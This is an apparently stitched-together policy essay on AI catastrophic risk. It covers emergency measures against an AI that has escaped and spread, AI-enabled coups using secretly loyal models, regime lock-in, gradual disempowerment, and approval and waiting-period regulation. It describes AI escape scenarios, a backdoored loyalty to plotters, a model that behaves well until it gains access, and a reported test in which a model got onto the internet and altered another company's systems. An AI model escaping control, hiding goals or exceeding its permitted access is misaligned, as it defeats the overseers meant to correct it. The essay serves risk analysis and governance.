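The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large computing centres may be better shielded than hospitals or homes, so the attack could do more damage to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

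Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but there is no single switch. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all 12 stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after a day. People would struggle to use the internet without names, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Interfering with the routes that data take would work better, but the US government would need to control nearly all of the world's largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably foreign.

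The internet's redundancy makes it hard to shut down by cutting physical connections. It has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. None of these measures would delete any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

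The third option is to send other software after the AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. Another would hunt for copies and remove them. Vermeer thinks such tools are relatively more likely to work, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A hunting program under tight human control may be too weak to succeed, and giving it enough independence to succeed may create a second uncontrolled AI. One advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the AI it was hunting would have to steal its computing power.

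Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one is therefore the top priority. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centres, and assumes that the AI has already spread or soon will. The paper is evidence that a late response would probably fail, but it has little bearing on the first hours, when one company may still be able to stop the AI by switching off its own machines.

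Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about preparation. He proposes manual shut-offs for energy systems, and autonomous machines whose hardware will not run without a cryptographic key that people hold. These measures would make some impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. They would also make an AI more dependent on persuading people, and its attempts could fail or expose it. But AI systems have become good at persuasion, and one could persuade the people who hold the key. Stockpiling food and medicine might help as much, because a government is more likely to order a week-long power shutdown if it knows its people can survive it.

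### A small group that takes power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow but gave up after three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and telephone workers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove that need.

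"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company's leaders could replace staff who had some loyalty to the law with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build a model could secretly train it to serve them, and it might keep that loyalty after an army or a ministry adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's, especially if AI had begun to speed up AI research. They could use it to plan, break into computers and design weapons.

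A plot that needs fewer people is much more likely to stay secret. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to 20, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real plotters and soldiers watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, and armies sometimes change sides all at once. AI copies that share the same training might never change sides.

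The conclusion depends on AI being able to do the coercive work as well as the planning. A language model can find flaws in a ministry's software, but for now guarding the ministry still takes soldiers, who can refuse orders. An elected leader who stays in office unlawfully may need less physical force than an outsider, because the police already take orders from the government. AI that can replace censors, tax inspectors and surveillance staff would help such a leader long before robot armies exist.

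It also depends on the plotters' AI being better than everyone else's, or at least on nobody else using theirs in time. Competition is a serious objection to this, because the best open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by about four months on general ability, so a monopoly on any particular level of AI may not last. But plotters need their advantage only once, and a four-month lead, though short for building an arsenal, is much longer than a three-day coup requires.

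A coup that relies on AI requires the AI to obey. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and such a model might refuse more consistently than a frightened conscript. Whether this safeguard works depends on who controls the model's weights and who can switch to another supplier. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months.

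A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out a danger to the plotters. They would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the AI had goals of its own, it could keep the power. This ought to deter a careful plotter, but everybody else would lose control whether the plotters or the AI ended up in power.

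### Whether such a regime could last indefinitely

Keeping power forever is very different from taking it. The best-known argument that AI could make permanent power possible is *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people can.

The argument starts from the claim that computers could preserve an institution's goals better than a paper constitution can. Later generations interpret a paper constitution differently, and the people who wrote it die. A digital record could be far more detailed, perhaps including AI systems that understand the goals thoroughly, and computers could correct errors by comparing copies. If each of ten copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of being ruined in a year, and the institution replaced ruined copies annually, the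 chance of losing all ten in one year would be one in 10^20.

The institution would then have AI systems carry out those goals. Human successors bring their own ambitions, but an institution could test an AI official, compare it with others and restore an earlier version if its behaviour drifted. Finally, the institution would need enough power to defeat anyone who might interfere. Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it.

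They claim only that this is possible. The hardest technical premise is that people can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. Error correction doesn't help with that, because it preserves a badly chosen goal or a hidden flaw just as well as a good goal. Holden Karnofsky had relied on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named lock-in as one of the weakest points of that argument. He called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and could offer only informal notes by Riedel as technical support. The 2022 report supplies much of the missing reasoning, but there is still nothing to test it on.

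History offers a check on the political premises. Regimes have ended in several ways, and AI would be better at preventing some of these than others.

| How regimes have ended | Example | What AI could change | What might still end the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Spain became a democracy after Franco died in 1975 | AI could go on applying a dead ruler's instructions | Heirs who fight over what the instructions mean |
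| Defection | Soviet special forces refused to attack in 1991 | Machines could replace soldiers and officials | Engineers who change the machines, or flaws in them |
| Rebellion | Crowds and then the army turned on Romania's Ceaușescu in 1989 | Surveillance could find organisers early | Sabotage of power lines and data centres |
| Economic failure | Decline weakened the Soviet Union before it broke up | AI could keep production going without willing workers | Shortages, or bad decisions by AI planners |
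| Foreign pressure | Vietnam's invasion ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979 | Little, unless one regime dominates the world | Other countries with advanced AI |

Of the ways a regime can lose power, AI would probably reduce defection the most, because defection threatens only regimes that need people. AI would affect foreign pressure less while rival powers exist, because they would have AI too. Some regimes have lasted for decades without AI, such as North Korea's, whose ruling family has passed on power twice since 1948.

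If each of the five causes has a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime will last about 20 years on average. If AI completely removed succession, defection and rebellion as causes, the average would rise to 50 years. For the average to reach a million years, the combined chance from all causes would have to fall to about one in a million a year. An institution would have to deal with almost every threat, including wars, natural disasters and faults that all its AI systems share. Competition between states and the wear on physical equipment are therefore strong objections to permanent lock-in as long as no single power controls the world.

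These objections are much weaker against a regime that lasts 50 or 100 years. Someone who is 30 when it begins may never see it end, so for them the loss of political freedom is irreversible in practice. A regime that lasts this long also has many more chances to make a mistake that really is permanent.

### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if no AI rebelled and nobody planned to seize power. They think current trends and incentives could lead to this without any single transformative advance in AI.

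In the economy, firms would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper and better, and then let it make business decisions. People would lose their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. In culture, AI would make a growing share of what people read and watch, and ideas could spread because they suited AI systems or exploited human weaknesses. In politics, a government that raised most of its money from AI companies and used AI to do its work would have less need to keep taxpayers content or officials loyal. Each change would make the others easier. For example, a company that no longer employed many voters could still lobby for laws that favoured automation, and AI-made media could persuade people to accept them.

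Each step could be a sensible choice for whoever took it. A firm that kept its staff might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that held back might fall behind a rival. In ordinary dependence on AI, people lose a skill or find it expensive to change suppliers. Here they also lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a correction.

The argument relies heavily on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them, which is only partly true. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote and other people care about them. Norway's government receives huge revenues from oil and gas and has remained democratic, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and people still run its ministries, courts and police. We have no example of a democracy that survived after its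 government almost entirely stopped needing human work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the strikes, protests and political movements that usually meet a disruptive technology. On this view, technology makes new outcomes possible, but people decide whether to pursue them. There is already some evidence of resistance, since many American voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote in November 2026.

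It is much easier to believe that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička says the historical comparisons are mainly heuristic and doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If AI could do all their work, they could strike for a year without stopping production. Resistance would therefore have the best chance while employers still needed people's work, but that is also when the threat would seem most speculative.

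Jedlička adds that resistance may also do damage. When customers expect a bank to fail and all withdraw their money, the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take everyone's work could cause a social breakdown before such AI exists. A society might then avoid gradual disempowerment but suffer a severe conflict instead.

### When a gradual process passes the point of correction

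The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive existential risks, which come as one abrupt event, with accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms build up. In her scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations slowly weaken society until it collapses and cannot recover.

Her version has a visible end, but an ordinary event may trigger it. Suppose a society can at first withstand a shock of size 100, and accumulated harms reduce that by 5 each year. After three years it can withstand 85, so a shock of 60 causes only a recession. After ten years it can withstand only 50, and the same shock is more than it can bear. Investigators might blame the shock, even though the society could have survived it before the harms accumulated.

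The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe may have no single defining event. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no such event. This makes it a poor fit for the automatic circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher proposes for accidental losses of control, because they need a trigger. A stock exchange can stop trading when prices fall by a fixed percentage in a day, but nobody knows what percentage of jobs or government decisions handed to AI should trigger a similar halt.

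The last chance to act may also come long before the danger is obvious. Suppose taxes on people's work supply 60 per cent of a government's revenue, and the share falls by 3 percentage points a year. Suppose also that the government will ignore ordinary citizens once the share drops below 30 per cent, and that passing and carrying out a major reform takes eight years. The share reaches 30 per cent after ten years, so people have to start the reform within two years, when the share is still 54 per cent. Anyone who raised the alarm then could point to a fall of only 6 percentage points. The 30 per cent threshold is made up for this example, and in reality people might learn where the threshold was only by crossing it.

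People could still test whether corrections work by making small ones. A legislature could take an AI system away from one agency for a month and see whether the agency copes. A court could overturn a decision that AI had recommended and see whether officials comply. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would be less informative, because a government might tolerate small corrections and block any that threatened its power.

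Some steps in a gradual process happen at identifiable times. Shu and Wei propose three limits: AI should never make decisions that are very hard to reverse, never directly control critical resources such as weapons and energy systems, and never expand its own powers without outside approval. Giving AI any of this authority usually takes a law, a contract or a change to someone's permissions, which outsiders can look for. They offer a theorem that people stay in charge if all three limits hold, but it more or less assumes its conclusion, and they expect pressure to save time and money to wear the limits down.

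This could happen without anyone changing the rule, if officials start approving AI recommendations without reading them. Auditors could measure how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject a recommendation. A rejection rate near zero might mean that the AI is nearly always right, so auditors would also need to insert recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the officials catch.

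## Sorting AI risks between supervised trials and approval in advance

Reversibility is already a factor in European AI regulation. The EU's AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Before the European Commission adds a use to the list, Article 7(2) requires it to consider 11 criteria, including how far an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Providers of systems for listed uses must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight before selling them. For most listed uses, providers certify their own compliance.

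Under the same article, no outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible. The Commission can add only uses that threaten one of these, so almost no candidate's harms can count as easily reversible. A wrongful job rejection falls into the same category as a patient's death, even if the applicant gets another interview the next week. The criterion supports caution in general, but it does little to help the Commission decide which uses need the most caution.

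Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure in its definition of a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system must report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, compared with 10 days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. Read literally, the definition would not have covered the 2015 power cut in Ukraine, because power was restored within about six hours. Two days may be too short for an operator to find out whether the damage is permanent.

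The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI lists characteristics that help a developer decide whether a risk is systemic, including effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse". Before going ahead, a developer that has signed the code must analyse any systemic risk it identifies, reduce it and decide for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. So none of these three provisions uses the irreversibility of a harm as a reason to make a company wait for a public authority's permission.

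### A procedure built on the recovery questions

A regulator could use the five recovery questions to choose between ordinary use with monitoring, a supervised trial with an exit, and approval in advance. It should apply them to a specific decision and not to a model as a whole, since the answers change when the developer of a hosted model publishes its weights. One possible procedure is:

1. Describe the worst failure for which there is credible evidence, such as test results, earlier incidents or a mechanism that specialists can't rule out.
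2. Ask whether it could leave nobody able and willing to correct it. If so, require approval in advance.
3. Ask whether severe harm could spread widely before anyone stopped the cause, or keep growing afterwards because nobody could reach every copy. If so, require approval in advance.
4. Ask whether people would notice the failure in time and could repair most of the damage. If both answers are yes, allow ordinary use with monitoring. Otherwise, require a supervised trial.

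A supervised trial needs a limit on its size, a written rule for when to stop and a working alternative to return to. Approval in advance shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must show that it meets stated safety conditions before proceeding. Officials would have to define "severe" and "credible" before seeing any applications, or they could end up sorting companies by how much they trust each one.

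| Decision | Would people notice in time? | Could severe harm outrun them? | Could they repair it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hiring tool | Yes, if someone pools the data | No | Mostly | Ordinary use with monitoring |
| Offering a companion chatbot to minors | Perhaps not for the first victims | No, while it is hosted | Not a death | Supervised trial |
| Giving an agent access to live systems | Depends on the records | Only in critical systems | Partly | Supervised trial, or approval for critical systems |
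| Publishing weights above a biological-risk threshold | Perhaps only after an attack | Yes | No | Approval in advance |
| Running frontier training inside a company | Uncertain | Yes, if the model or its weights get out | Uncertain | Approval in advance for certain steps |

An employer can switch off a hiring tool and reopen rejected applications, so the main difficulty is noticing the mistake. Suppose the tool rejects 40 per cent of qualified women and 30 per cent of qualified men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven with 100 applicants of each sex, but hardly ever with 1,000 of each. A large employer could therefore detect such a gap by monitoring its own results, while small employers would have to pool theirs. If nobody is willing to collect the data, the tool belongs in a supervised trial.

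**A companion chatbot for minors.** The company can stop a hosted chatbot, but it can't repair a death, and a small trial would not detect a modest rise in suicides. It could still reveal dangerous replies. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15 per cent of users a week, a trial with 2,000 teenagers would produce about three conversations a week with signs of possible suicidal intent, few enough for a specialist to read every one. Over six months there would be 78. If the chatbot mishandled one in 20 of them, the reviewers would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. (Teenagers may have a different rate, and the same few could account for many of the conversations.)

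The trial would also need parents' consent and would have to phase out the chatbot, because some of the teenagers might become attached to it. Testing the chatbot on adults and simulated users first would catch some mistakes before they reached the teenagers.

In an ordinary company, an AI agent with access to live systems could start in a copy of the system and then get permission to make changes that staff know how to reverse. Someone should test a way to shut the agent out before it starts work, because rebuilding a compromised service did not keep OpenAI's agents out. If the system runs a power grid or a chemical plant, the operator should need approval in advance, because severe harm could happen before anyone reacted.

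Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model above a biological-risk threshold such as CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. The developer would first have to show that publication adds little to what people can already do, even after someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards. The regulator could let the developer offer a hosted version in the meantime.

**An internal frontier training run** is the hardest of the five cases to sort, because most of the run is harmless computation that the company can stop at any time. The danger rises when the weights become worth stealing, when the model gets access to tools and when it starts helping to build its successor. A single decision before training would come too early to address these changes. It makes more sense to require approval of the company's security before training and again before staff use the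 model widely.

### What sandboxes can show

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, limited in scale and time, in which some rules are relaxed or applied with guidance. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, national authorities can suspend testing in a sandbox, temporarily or permanently, if nothing can adequately reduce a significant risk. Companies remain liable for damage to others, but authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act if they follow the agreed plan and official guidance in good faith.

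The Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one national sandbox running. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

Article 60, which covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside sandboxes, has a more useful reversibility rule than Article 7. A company may run such a test only if people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. But if the authority doesn't answer an application within 30 days, the test is approved by default unless national law provides otherwise, so a risky test could go ahead because an understaffed authority never read the plan.

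Most of the experience with sandboxes comes from finance and provides little evidence about safety. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering than comparable companies that hadn't entered. This suggests that a sandbox can reassure investors, but it doesn't show that customers suffered fewer losses or that regulators wrote better rules. The regulator also chose which companies got in, so some of the difference may exist because it picked promising ones.

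Suspending a test stops only what the company still controls. If a company tests a hosted service in a sandbox with 2,000 accounts, it can end the test by closing them all. Running a sandbox for published weights makes no sense, because the first participant could give a copy to everyone else.

### Why approving AI is harder than approving a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual model for proposals to license advanced AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Because the regulator can refuse approval, a firm that wants it has to follow the testing rules. Most of the cost comes from the experiments, not the decision.

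The system works for drugs because several conditions hold. The regulator knows what it is regulating, usually a particular molecule, and which firm is responsible. It can see that tests are taking place, and it knows roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have good ways of measuring liver damage and estimating its likelihood.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions. The product is hard to define because developers keep altering a model and customers add tools to it. Several companies may share the work. Some harms can spread from one place to another, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to unanticipated harms. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the tests before building a system that depends on them.

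The FDA can also take a drug off the market, which, as Carpenter and Ezell note, makes approval reversible in practice. A developer can likewise withdraw a hosted model, so a regulator could approve one on imperfect evidence. Nobody can recall published weights, so a lack of good tests would do the most damage when a regulator is deciding whether to approve their release.

The companies' own proposals leave much of this work undone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework OpenAI published in June covers overriding state law in far more detail than measuring risks, setting thresholds and creating assessment bodies. Congress could pass such a framework quickly, before anyone is qualified to run it.

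### A developer's promise to itself

Without a law, developers have set their own conditions for going ahead. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

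A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the public may face nearly the same danger from less careful companies. But this also means that the promise was weakest under intense competition, which is probably when people would most need it. A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did, without asking anyone outside.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the companies' risk reports, which sometimes reveal embarrassing facts, but doubts that a legal duty to publish them would restrain a company determined to get around it. Such a company could meet every formal requirement and leave out whatever mattered. An approval rule would be harder to satisfy on paper if the regulator ran some of the tests itself.

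### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal law that Anthropic was showing lawmakers in October 2026 would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and meet the threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

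Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend it. Developers would also have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

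Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below the draft bill's threshold, and that AI-powered fraud would not count at all. These gaps matter less if other laws deal with those harms. Courts can order compensation for fraud, and a state can fine a company whose chatbot endangers children. The draft would override some state rules, but those listed in press reports concern risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

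A more serious weakness is that the threshold measures the size of a harm and ignores whether anyone could undo it. A cyberattack that froze $2 billion in bank accounts for a week might pass the threshold, though customers would get most of their money back. The word "imminent" suits published weights particularly badly, because an attacker might need two years to turn a model's advice into a weapon. The attack would not be imminent on the day of publication, and by the time it was, a court order could no longer recall the model. For an irreversible release, the legal test should be whether the last chance to prevent the harm is imminent.

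Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would probably have had to persuade a judge before the government could force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic therefore has an obvious interest in this part of the bill, as do its customers.

The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. A fixed fee doesn't remove it, because a developer may not rehire a strict evaluator. Anthropic's own June framework included a better solution. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a developer couldn't choose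 the most lenient one.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft AI bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. That rival House bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft is closer to monitoring with an emergency stop than to approval in advance, because a developer could release a model unless the government proved it dangerous.

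### A waiting period before AI helps build AI

Six weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might develop the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes that people can build AI safely.

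Several of these principles amount to approval in advance. Regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The essay proposes no thresholds and leaves a qualified agency to set them, so we can't tell yet how many models this rule would block.

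The most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Amodei thinks today's AI can't build its own successor without people but may soon be able to. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next one.

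The wait makes sense as a way to protect the kind of recovery covered by the fifth question. If a flawed model helps design its successor, the successor may share the flaw and hide it better. After several rounds, the people in charge may no longer understand the systems well enough to correct them, whereas at the start of the wait they can still discard one model.

The wait would not slow progress by much, though. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Researchers in the simulation kept working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse. At the same ratio as the 60-day wait, a 90-day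 wait would gain only about six months, compared with the year or two Amodei had earlier argued for.

Those figures depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up research, and nobody can check that forecast yet. They are also a poor measure of whether the wait would serve its purpose. Even if superintelligence arrived only four months later, 60 days of testing could be enough to catch a dangerous flaw, provided the testers knew what to look for and had the power to extend the wait.

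Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

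An auditor could check part of this. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that developers file a digital fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor. Nobody could use that version except for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and eventually 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model.

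The fingerprint would prove when the wait began and keep the company from quietly swapping in another version, but it would not prove that nobody had used the model during the wait. For that, the auditor would need the company's usage records and someone inside who could tell whether they were complete. The proposal lets training continue, partly because stopping it whenever a developer submitted a version would encourage developers to submit fewer versions.

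### The review that leaves out open weights

The US government already reviews some advanced models before release. After President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, his administration set up a review that is officially voluntary. By mid-October the administration still hadn't published the framework. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

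Few details of the US government's AI risk review have emerged, but it apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and others against restricting such models. He agrees with them that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that open models should still be reviewed. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently need no review under the current rules.

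This is backwards under the sorting procedure, because the government examines models that a provider could withdraw the same day and exempts open models, which nobody could recall. Exempting the many open models that are too weak to do serious harm would be reasonable, but a capability threshold would exempt them just as well.

Supporters of the exemption reply that users can strip out an open model's safeguards, which makes testing them pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. A stronger answer is that a review can test the model with its safeguards removed, and so measure the danger that will exist after publication.

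He also thinks a ban on a model that failed its review would work better than critics expect, because the government could act against download sites and cloud companies. The government still could not remove copies that people already had, so the review is much more useful before publication than after.

### Where the sorting can go wrong

The procedure requires officials to judge a risk before they have seen the harm, so they will sometimes be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 new systems could do severe and irreversible damage. A screening test catches nine of them, and the tenth goes into a trial or ordinary use. The test also flags 5 per cent of the harmless systems, or about 50, so about five out of six systems sent for approval are harmless. If each unnecessary approval cost $20 million, the total would be about $1 billion. That would be worth paying if the nine disasters prevented would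 each have cost more than about $110 million.

Because a regulator may sort a system into the wrong class, trials should be small enough that people could bear the result of a mistake. The regulator also needs triggers for moving a system to a stricter class, such as an agent gaining new permissions or a provider deciding to publish a model's weights. These safeguards work only for dangers that show up gradually, because a model that behaves well until it has enough access to cause a disaster would pass every earlier trial.

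Harm that crosses borders is harder to manage because one country's approval requirement doesn't stop developers elsewhere from publishing. MacCarthy suggests making safety review a condition of access to the US market and cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers. The market condition would influence a company that wants American customers, but not a group that gives its model away for political reasons.

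Reversible decisions can also add up to an irreversible one. Suppose each hospital in a region needs 30 extra staff to handle admissions by hand when its AI system fails, and the region has 60 people who can do it. If the systems at two hospitals failed at once, both hospitals could recover. When a third hospital buys the same system, its application looks like the first two, but a shared fault would now leave one hospital without the extra staff. With ten hospitals, it would leave eight without them. A regulator that examines each purchase separately would approve all ten, so it also needs to set a limit for the region.

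Approval rules can protect large companies from competition. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, arguing that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and keep others out. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, so a small firm would not face them until it became a serious rival. An approval that costs $30 million would take 0.3 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 30 per cent of a $100 million one.

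Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large firms, because the regulator can watch them all. Approval in turn increases concentration, though public funding for the tests would reduce the advantage of size. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Published reasons, a right of appeal and an expiry date for the rule would help align those officials, though secret evidence about weapons would limit how much they could publish.

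### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rely much less on approval in advance. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They think nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, so they prefer policies that help whether or not the worst fears are justified, such as stronger defences, better incident reporting and more technical skill in government.

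Their main objection is that restriction is brittle. It has to keep a capability from spreading anywhere, which becomes harder as training gets cheaper. When it fails, people may have few defences because they were counting on it. Restriction also concentrates AI in a few companies, whose mistakes then affect everybody. Defences near the point of attack don't depend on controlling every model. An email provider that blocks fraudulent messages protects its users whether a person or an AI wrote them.

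The objection is strong for most of the risks people face today. It also partly applies to dangerous weights, since open models have recently matched the abilities of closed ones within months. A government that delayed a release and did nothing else would only postpone the problem.

But resilience works only if people survive the error with enough left to learn from it, and even Wildavsky accepted that some errors were too large for this. Studying thousands of failed and successful frauds leads to better email filters, but nobody can let several engineered pandemics happen in order to improve the defences against them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an official who may restrict anything that might be catastrophic can restrict almost anything. The procedure therefore requires credible evidence about a particular failure.

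The two approaches can also support each other. Resilience measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders and stockpiling respirators take time to put in place, and refusing to approve one release can provide some of that time. A regulator could attach a list of defences to the refusal, with a date for each, and reconsider the release when they are ready.
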